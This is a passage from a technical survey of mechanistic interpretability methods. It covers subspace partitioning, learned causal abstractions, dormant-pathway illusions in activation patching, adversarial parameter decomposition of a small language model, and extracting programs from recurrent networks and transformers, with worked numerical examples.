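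For example, two yes-or-no variables might be stored as the activations $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If each coordinate is its own block, every point has a neighbour with the same value in each block, so the objective is 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the values in each block are $\sqrt2$, 0, 0 and $-\sqrt2$. The points at $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ are each $\sqrt2$ from their nearest neighbour in that block, and the objective rises to 1.41.

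Turning slightly away from 45 degrees in either direction makes the objective even worse, so training can get stuck there. Huang and Hahn ran into this problem in their toy models and had more success when they randomly remixed pairs of blocks during training.

The objective also has a link to information theory. The total correlation of the blocks is

$$C(X_1,\ldots,X_S) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H(X_s) - H(X_1,\ldots,X_S),$$

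where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. With two blocks, $C$ is their mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. In the example, each correct block has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so $C = 0$. After the 45-degree rotation, each block has 1.5 bits and the pair still has 2, so $C = 1$.

A rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the blocks lowers $C$. Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, which is why the objective tends to make the blocks independent. The connection is only heuristic, because the usual entropy estimate averages the logarithm of the distance, while the objective uses the distance itself.

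Nobody knows in advance how large the blocks should be, so Huang and Hahn start with small blocks of equal size. During training, they regularly estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, divided by the pair's combined number of dimensions. They merge pairs above a threshold and continue training until no pair exceeds it. A person still chooses the starting size and the threshold. In language models the blocks start with at least 32 dimensions, so the method can't isolate a variable that needs only one or two.

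### Do the blocks correspond to variables?

In a toy model that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered one six-dimensional subspace for each group. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn tested it on five pieces of information from circuits that researchers already understood, such as the identity of the previous token. They patched each subspace separately and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace accounts for all of it.

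The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal component analysis and 0.21 for random rotations. Huang and Hahn (2026) later added a baseline that clusters sparse autoencoder features, which averaged 0.56. These results favour the method, but the 0.71 comes from the settings that scored best on these same tests. The choice of partition therefore relied partly on knowledge of the circuits, although training the rotation did not.

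To interpret a subspace, the researchers collected other inputs with similar activations in it and looked for what those inputs had in common. For one occurrence of the word "a", separate subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token "under", the position in the text, and the topic of permits. These roles were mostly consistent across inputs, but some changed with the context, and some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

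No detailed circuits were available for the larger models, so Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict known facts instead. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeats the sentence up to the name of the field. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen2.5-1.5B normally copied the answer from such prompts about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, whose field the model couldn't recall. After this change, the model copied the answer every time. When the replacement contents came from a prompt that disrupted only copying, changing the same subspace had no effect. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying.

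This is good evidence that the partition separates two mechanisms in at least one layer, but it doesn't show how one subspace affects another. Huang and Hahn suggest using the model's weights to connect subspaces across layers, which would produce a circuit that applies to every input.

### Learning a causal model from neurons

A causal abstraction is a small causal model whose interventions match corresponding interventions on the network. Suppose two neurons hold 2 and 3, and a variable $z$ in the small model stands for their sum, 5. A state map $\tau$ translates the neurons' values into the value of $z$. If a researcher sets the first neuron to 0, an intervention map $\omega$ translates that change into the small model, where the rule for $z$ becomes 0 plus the second neuron. Both routes now give 3. In general, for every allowed intervention $i$ on the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, the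 high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{H}^{\omega(i)}} = \tau\!\left(\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{L}^{i}}\right).$$

The distribution of outcomes must be the same whether one intervenes on the neurons and then summarises them, or summarises first and then intervenes.

Researchers usually propose $\mathcal{H}$ themselves and then test it, for instance with distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace that matches each proposed variable. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn $\mathcal{H}$ from the neurons instead. They assume that neurons influence each other through a small number of hidden factors. The matrix $Q$ records which neurons feed each factor, $R$ records which neurons each factor feeds, and the graph between neurons is

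$$A = Q \diamond R^\top, \qquad A_{ij} = \bigvee_k \left(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\right).$$

In this Boolean product, neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$ if at least one factor connects them. Here is a small case with neurons 1 to 3 as the rows of $A$, neurons 4 to 6 as its columns, and two factors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \diamond \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

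Neuron 2 reaches neuron 5 through both factors. Ordinary multiplication would give 2 for that entry, but in Boolean arithmetic it is 1.

A matrix can usually be factorised in many ways. For instance, splitting a factor into two identical copies changes nothing about the neurons. Saulus and colleagues rule out such alternatives by assuming that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one neuron that receives input only from it. They call this the anchor assumption.

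We can use anchors to read the factors from $A$. Neuron 1 feeds only the first factor, so its row, $(1,1,0)$, lists exactly the neurons that this factor feeds. The same holds for neuron 3 and the second factor. Neuron 2 feeds both factors, so its row contains both of the other rows. The anchor rows are therefore those that contain no smaller nonzero row. Applying the same rule to columns gives neurons 4 and 6, whose columns list the neurons that feed each factor.

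Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a valid causal abstraction of the neurons whenever the network has this structure. With anchors, $Q$ and $R$ are also unique except for the numbering of the factors. The factors' values are harder to determine, because a network that stores $z$ and one that stores $z^3$ can behave identically if later neurons take the cube root. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it, its values are unique except for scale and zero point.

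These guarantees depend on further assumptions, including that no unmeasured cause affects several neurons and that the researcher knows the number of factors. Saulus and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that some neurons in a large network contribute to only one concept. But every factor needs two such anchor neurons, and polysemanticity makes it less certain that they exist.

In practice, they train a model to predict each neuron from its causes while enforcing the anchors and keeping the graph sparse and free of loops. They tested it on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. When at least one side of the mechanism was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When both sides were nonlinear, this fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave between 0.70 and 0.79.

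Even wrong factors can score fairly well on this measure. In the settings with a reported comparison, the true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70 after a random rotation mixed them. The learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, so the margin was sometimes small.

The only test on trained networks used five small MLPs that decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. The obvious method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The search learned three factors from the activations of 96 neurons, one of which had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match on the nonlinear measure was 0.32 for divisibility by 3 and 0.55 for divisibility by 6, compared with at most 0.14 for unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7.

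The unrelated properties are a weak control, however, because they are also unrelated to the network's answer. If all numbers are equally likely, a factor that only copied the correct answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is well above 0.45, which is evidence for a variable that tracks even numbers. The 0.32 for divisibility by 3 is below 0.63, so the result gives little reason to think that the search found a separate variable for it. Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may solve the task in some other way.

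### Dormant pathways

A subspace can control a behaviour even if the network doesn't use that subspace to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with three hidden neurons. In a numerical version of their example, an input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third transmits the input to the output.

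Now we patch a run on $x=1$ with a run on $x=3$, but only along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(3,0,3)$. Along $v$ they differ by $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1,1,0)$ and produces $(2,1,1)$. The output is now $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as patching the third neuron would give. But the patch worked by using the variation in the first neuron to activate the second neuron, which no input activates.

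The size of the change doesn't reveal the problem. The patch has length 1.41, while the two natural activations are 2.83 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a single learned direction is never longer than the difference between the two activations, so it can activate a dormant pathway without producing unusually large values.

Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into the part that can't affect the output and the part that can, then patching along the second part alone. In the example, this patch has no effect because the second neuron is zero in both runs. If the effect remains, that is evidence against the illusion. They also compare how much the activations vary along each part, since a dormant part varies very little.

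Another comparison is to patch the whole activation. For indirect object identification, patching one direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP gave −8% on the same scale. But a direction can have a larger effect than the whole layer without being an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that this was also true of a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated.

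Wu and colleagues have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A direction that reliably changes the output may be enough for steering a model, but not for recovering a learned algorithm, because the intervention creates a mechanism that the network doesn't run on its own.

Algorithmic core extraction is partly protected against this illusion. In the three-neuron network, it returns the direction $(1,0,1)$, which includes the idle first neuron because its activation varies with the third's. It can't include the dormant second neuron, since the core contains only directions along which the activations vary. Schiffman cites the illusion as a reason to rely on ablations, but acknowledges that ablations can also produce activations outside the normal range. An unusual combination of values could still activate something in a later layer.

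Neighbour distance minimisation finds subspaces without using the model's output, so it doesn't select for directions with a large effect. A large subspace could still contain a dormant pathway. In the Qwen experiment, the model followed the text every time, whether the 256-dimensional subspace or the entire activation was replaced, which makes an illusion less likely there.

Saulus and colleagues have only correlational evidence for the factors they learned from the divisibility networks. They leave it to future work to test whether intervening on such factors changes what a network does. That test will be vulnerable to the same illusion, because many settings of the neurons give a factor the same value, and some of those settings may never occur naturally.

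## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

Features, subspaces and causal factors all describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Some researchers instead take apart the weights, because the weights carry out the computation. A network's weights, written as one long list, form a vector in parameter space. Parameter decomposition searches for vectors that add up to this one and that each do a separate job.

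Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space holds this fact, even though the neurons involved may lie in several layers. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but subtracting the vector should make no difference on any other input. A mechanism in this sense is a part of the weights that the network needs on some inputs but not on others.

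The earlier example of three features stored as arrows in a plane shows this on a small scale. The matrix that stores them has one column for each arrow, and it splits into three pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.87\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

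Each piece is a rank-one matrix, a column multiplied by a row. The row determines which input direction the piece responds to, and the column determines the direction of its output. If only the first feature is present, the other two pieces give zero, so deleting them doesn't change the output. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would return only two pieces here, and each would mix several features. Parameter decomposition can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition.

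### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues began the current line of work in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD trains a set of components to add up to the original weights, while keeping each component simple and using few of them on any input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those weights, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty favours components that have low rank and span few layers. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors, including one model that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

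Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three obstacles to using APD on real networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The value of $k$ has to be nearly right, and nobody knows the right value for a real network. Gradients are often a poor guide to which components a network's output depends on.

SPD splits individual weight matrices into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Storing a subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix. Small trained functions predict how much the network needs each subcomponent on a given input. SPD tests these predictions by shrinking the subcomponents predicted to be less necessary by random amounts and checking whether the output stays the same. It recovered the mechanisms of all three APD toy models and of two harder models on which APD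 had failed.

Random amounts are a weak test because they seldom produce the combinations that do the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for those combinations. They applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model, which nobody had done with APD or SPD.

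### Adversarial parameter decomposition step by step

VPD repeats the following steps on batches of text:

1. Write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder, $W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$. Each $V_c$ is a direction that the subcomponent reads, and each $U_c$ is a direction that it writes. The remainder $\Delta$ ensures that the parts add up to $W$ exactly.
2. Feed the model's activations to a second network, the causal-importance function. For every subcomponent at every token position, it predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
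3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m = g + (1-g)r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r$.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original output. Do this with random values of $r$, and again with values that the adversary has chosen to make the divergence as large as it can.
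5. Adjust the subcomponents and the causal-importance function together to reduce the total loss.

The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under the adversary's masks | The output survives even the worst permitted combination of ablations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | The output survives typical ablations |
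| Importance minimality | Total importance at each token position | Few subcomponents are necessary at once |
| Frequency minimality | An extra cost for subcomponents that are often necessary | Unrelated mechanisms go into separate subcomponents |
| Remainder size | Average squared size of the entries of $\Delta$ | The subcomponents account for nearly all of the weights |

The frequency term is there because a rank-one matrix can hold more than one mechanism. For instance, two mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix, since $UV_A^\top + UV_B^\top = U(V_A+V_B)^\top$. Let $s_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ be the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over $N$ token positions, where the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The two minimality terms are

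$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{importance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 32 of 64 positions and 0 at the others. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each necessary at 16 positions leaves the importance term at 0.5 but lowers the frequency term from 2.52 to 2.04, so the split helps only because of the frequency term.

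The causal-importance function can be much larger than the model under study. Going by its listed dimensions, the function used for the language model described below has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model itself.

### Why every combination has to work

Suppose three components contribute to a network's output of 2. Component A adds 5, component B subtracts 5, and component C adds 2.

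| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 |
| Only the third | 2 |
| The third and A | 7 |
| The third and B | −3 |

The network runs both A and B, and removing either one alone ruins the output. Removing both together leaves the output unchanged, so a method that tested only this joint ablation could classify both as unnecessary. VPD can give a component an importance of 0 only if the output stays the same under every combination of ablations, so it counts both A and B as necessary.

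This example also shows why an adversary helps. If A and B both had an importance of 0, the masked output would be wrong by $5(r_A - r_B)$. Random masks typically give an error of about 2, but the adversary can reach 5 by keeping one component and removing the other.

A method that tested only joint ablations could accept a decomposition unrelated to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a decomposition with a separate component for each training input, built to produce the right output for that input alone, plus one more that makes the components sum to the original weights. Each input would need only its own component and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table of the training data. Testing other combinations exposes this, because the components for other inputs are then partly active and make the output wrong.

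The same requirement should make it possible to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output for each input.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a broad collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not its embedding or unembedding. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents stayed in use. An average token position needed 205 of them, about 2% of those in use.

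The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text without the remainder. Cross-entropy is the average error in predicting the next token. The last column gives the share of total training compute that the original model had used when it was equally good.

| Weights used | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
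| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The losses differ only slightly, but small differences in cross-entropy take a lot of training to achieve. With only the subcomponents that VPD marks as necessary, the model performs as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training. The researchers know of only one other report of this measure, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave a loss equivalent to using 10% of its training compute. They warn that comparing the two results assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

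The decomposition also breaks down when the adversary has more time to search:

| Adversary's optimisation steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of a token, the masked model would still give it a probability of 44% at a divergence of 0.83, but less than one in 70 billion at 25.3. The adversary can therefore remove sets of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents that are essential when taken together.

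### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network in superposition may contain many unused mechanisms that each add a little noise, and this noise normally cancels out. If 100 unused mechanisms contribute 0.1 each, half positive and half negative, random masks typically change the output by about 0.3. An adversary that removes only the negative ones changes it by 5, but concluding that the network needs all 100 mechanisms on that input would be unhelpful.

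They suggest basing the standard on the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. For example, someone who removes the subcomponents for biology wants the model to behave normally on other subjects. Disturbing a few unrelated inputs would be a small problem, but it would be serious if there were many. They therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of 128 passages during evaluation, so that it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

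This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't account for the results in the table. The divergence of 25.3 arose when values had to be shared, so it isn't just the result of an adversary adapting to single passages. The researchers say they don't know whether the decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, but they expect that much higher robustness is possible.

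### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace an MLP with a sparse imitation, whereas VPD keeps the original architecture and removes parts of its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods by replacing all four MLPs in their model at once. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the cross-entropy less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did, under three ways of counting active parts. However, the comparison gave VPD an advantage because its training rewards a correct final output, while the transcoders were trained only to match activations at each layer.

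The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. VPD had no general advantage over these, and the results depended on whether each transcoder received clean activations from the original model or activations that already contained errors from the replaced layers before it. Ordinary transcoders trained on clean activations raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors from earlier layers could accumulate. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests, and also when the researchers replaced only one layer. VPD is less accurate than the best transcoder under that transcoder's training conditions, but much more stable when the conditions change. The transcoders' instability suggests that they had partly learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs.

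VPD also showed less feature splitting than transcoders. When the researchers gave it up to eight times as many subcomponents, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by their count, whereas larger transcoders used nearly all of their extra features.

Repeated runs agreed less well. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from a run with a different random start, and the read and write directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. A perfect match scores 1, and untrained directions score 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 when trained layer by layer, but 0.44 when trained on the final output. The researchers doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition.

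### Attention, a pronoun and an emoticon

VPD can help explain why a head attends where it does, whereas the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed. VPD splits the query and key matrices too, so each attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. In the second layer of the language model, one such pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect. A search that treats each head as a unit would divide this mechanism among several heads.

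Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances for this prediction, which left 150 subcomponents. In the strongest pathway, attention in the last layer carries information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". Removing one attention subcomponent from this pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his". Another pathway detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

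When the researchers fitted the importances without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, nearly all of them from these two pathways. The small circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. But when an adversary partly restored the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but the small circuit omits others that suppress competing predictions. It is easy to read because it leaves out most of the computation, and the researchers don't claim to understand all 150 subcomponents in the larger circuit.

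The same subcomponents also let researchers edit the model. Several of them are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon such as ":)". The researchers changed the write direction of one to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and elsewhere. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticons but more across the whole dataset. The researchers describe the emoticon task as cherry-picked, so the result shows only that a person can sometimes make a predictable change by hand.

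### Results on other small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) had earlier adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original causal-importance functions processed each token separately, so they could assign the word "bank" the same importance wherever it appeared in a sentence. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the predicted importance could depend on the surrounding tokens.

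SPD was first tested on a two-layer transformer with a known task. A special token appears twice in a random sequence, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the special token's first appearance. SPD found the expected two steps. In the first layer, the token to copy attends to the special token before it, and in the second, the final special token attends to the token to copy. Five of the six query, key and value matrices used one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy. However, the decomposed model's attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original's.

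They then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 subcomponents in use, three in the first MLP were specific to the athletes' names. Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and hardly affected the prediction for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

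Two sentences use so little of the network that training can build new computation out of unused weights. Christensen and Smith addressed this by replacing only some layers at a time, but they didn't test the result with an adversary. They also point out that an edit can change a fact even if it is made somewhere the network doesn't store that fact, so the suppression experiment doesn't establish where the facts are stored.

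### Splitting gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in parameter space without requiring them to add up to the weights. Their method, L3D, pairs each input with another chosen at random and measures the divergence $D$ between the two outputs. The gradient $\nabla_W D$ shows how small changes to the weights would affect that divergence. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions that can rebuild every such gradient from a few of them at a time:

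$$\nabla_W D \approx V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\mathrm{in}}\,\nabla_W D.$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{in}}$ converts the gradient into one number per direction, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest of these numbers, and $V_{\mathrm{out}}$ converts them back.

In a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, each learned direction matched the weights for one feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are present. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained the matching feature. The researchers describe their results on a real transformer and an image network as preliminary.

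A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current weights, so L3D could miss redundant mechanisms, just as plain EAP can miss redundant edges. In networks with more complicated loss landscapes, moving the weights along a learned direction also doesn't reliably switch off a computation.

### What the decomposition presupposes

VPD needs no task, contrasting prompts or proposed algorithm, but it assumes that the network is modular, meaning that different inputs use different parts of the weights. A mechanism that every input needs could still appear as a subcomponent, but the pressure to use few subcomponents would do little to separate it from other mechanisms. The results also depend on the training text, because VPD learns what is necessary only on the inputs it receives.

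VPD treats low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins for simplicity, since Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. People also have to set the weights of the loss terms and the learning rates, and some of these need extensive tuning for each new model. Finding mechanisms that span several matrices requires another step, which groups subcomponents that are often necessary at the same token position. This grouping can miss mechanisms such as copying, whose parts act at different positions.

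Like circuits of heads and MLPs, the circuits that researchers draw from subcomponents are not complete programs. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the princess graph alone.

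## Extracting a readable program

Unlike a circuit graph, a program is something a person can run on a new input to compare its output with the network's. A program can also cover inputs of every length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that copies a list of distinct items. After "14 23 6", a separator and "14", the network has to produce "23". The pair "14 23" could have been anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn between token positions needs a connection from every possible position. A program needs only one instruction, which is to find the place where the previous item equals the current one and copy the item there.

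In the earlier form of this work, which began in the 1990s, researchers try to extract finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. A recurrent network instead has a hidden vector that changes after every symbol. On simple tasks these vectors often fall into tight clusters, so researchers can treat each cluster as a state and record which state follows it for each input symbol. The resulting table works on strings of any length, but it can be too long to understand. For example, an automaton that keeps a running total modulo 100 has 100 states and a table of 10,000 entries, while a person would write $(a+b) \bmod 100$.

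### From hidden states to formulas

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the step from table to formula. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), works on recurrent networks of the form

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ is the hidden state and $y_i$ is the output. It has five steps:

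1. Search for the smallest network that answers a whole test batch correctly.
2. Simplify its weights. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix doesn't change the outputs if the surrounding weights compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to choose coordinates that interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Turn the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. If they lie on a lattice, each one equals $Ak + b$, where $k$ is a list of whole numbers. If the number of clusters is a power of two, they can stand for bits.
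4. Write $f$ and $g$ as lookup tables and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.
5. Insert the formulas into a ready-made Python program that loops over the input.

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the third step with hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5. Their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so the states are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works even though no state with $k=3$ appeared in the data. In several dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the volumes of the lattice's cells.

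For bits, the fourth step compares a few standard ways of writing a Boolean function and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tries every expression of up to six symbols built from ten operations, including addition, absolute value and remainder.

### Running parity

One of the tasks is to read a list of bits and report after each one whether the number of ones so far is odd. The smallest network that MIPS found for this has a hidden state of just one number. That number only has to distinguish two cases:

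| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

MIPS has only two unlabelled clusters, so it tries both ways of calling them 0 and 1. If 0 means even, the next state is the exclusive or of the current state and the input, which is 1 when the two differ, and the output is the state itself. With the labels swapped, the update rule is the same but the output has to be one minus the state. The first labelling gives a shorter program, so MIPS keeps it. Slightly tidied, the program is:

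```python
def f(s):
    a = 0
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):
        a = a ^ s[i]      # exclusive or
        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

If the input begins 1, 0, 1, 1, the output begins 1, 1, 0, 1. The loop runs ten times because the lists had ten bits. Replacing 10 with the length of the list makes the program correct for any list, but the network may still fail on a list of a thousand bits because its hidden state could drift away from the two clusters.

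### What MIPS could and could not extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 that MIPS solved.

Most of the 32 programs are simple. Nineteen only copy, add or subtract numbers, for example to report the input from three steps earlier. MIPS solved running addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

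Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In one, the hidden states almost form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong numbers in the lookup table. A person can often still see the intended rule, but an exact search for a formula finds nothing. This happened on a task that subtracts one absolute value from another. In the other, the network stores a continuous quantity, so there are no separate states to find. They say this is why tasks that ask which number has appeared most often failed.

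A correct program isn't always readable. The paper prints two programs for adding up the last five inputs. One stores the five inputs and adds them, while the other updates five variables with rules such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. Both give the same answers, but the second makes a simple procedure hard to see. The simplification in step 2 is meant to avoid such programs, and it sometimes determined whether MIPS found a program at all.

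A program has the advantage that people can prove things about it. For the addition of two binary numbers, MIPS found the usual method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The researchers translated this program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and added the necessary annotations by hand. They proved that it gives the right result for all pairs of ten-bit numbers, about a million pairs. The proof applies to the program and not directly to the network. MIPS counts a task as solved when the program gets it right, so the evidence that the program and the network agree is that both were right on the test data.

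### Rewriting a transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues translate transformers trained in the ordinary way into programs in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer.

| Instruction | What it does | Corresponding part |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Scores every position up to the current one | A head's queries and keys |
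| `aggregate` | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by the scores | The head's attention |
| `element_wise_op` | Applies a function at each position separately | An MLP |
| `project` | Converts a variable into a score for each possible output | The unembedding |

Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is there, and `pos` is a list of the same kind marking which position it is.

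The translation works by expanding brackets. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be the values of `token` and `pos` at position $i$, and let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices that embed them. The residual stream starts as $Et_i + Pp_i$. A first-layer head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ scores position $j$ from position $i$ as

$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j + Pp_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of `token` and `pos`, and each term becomes a `select` instruction. The first is $t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j$. The matrix in parentheses has one row and one column per token, instead of per network dimension, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The network's dimensions would be harder to read because they usually mean nothing individually.

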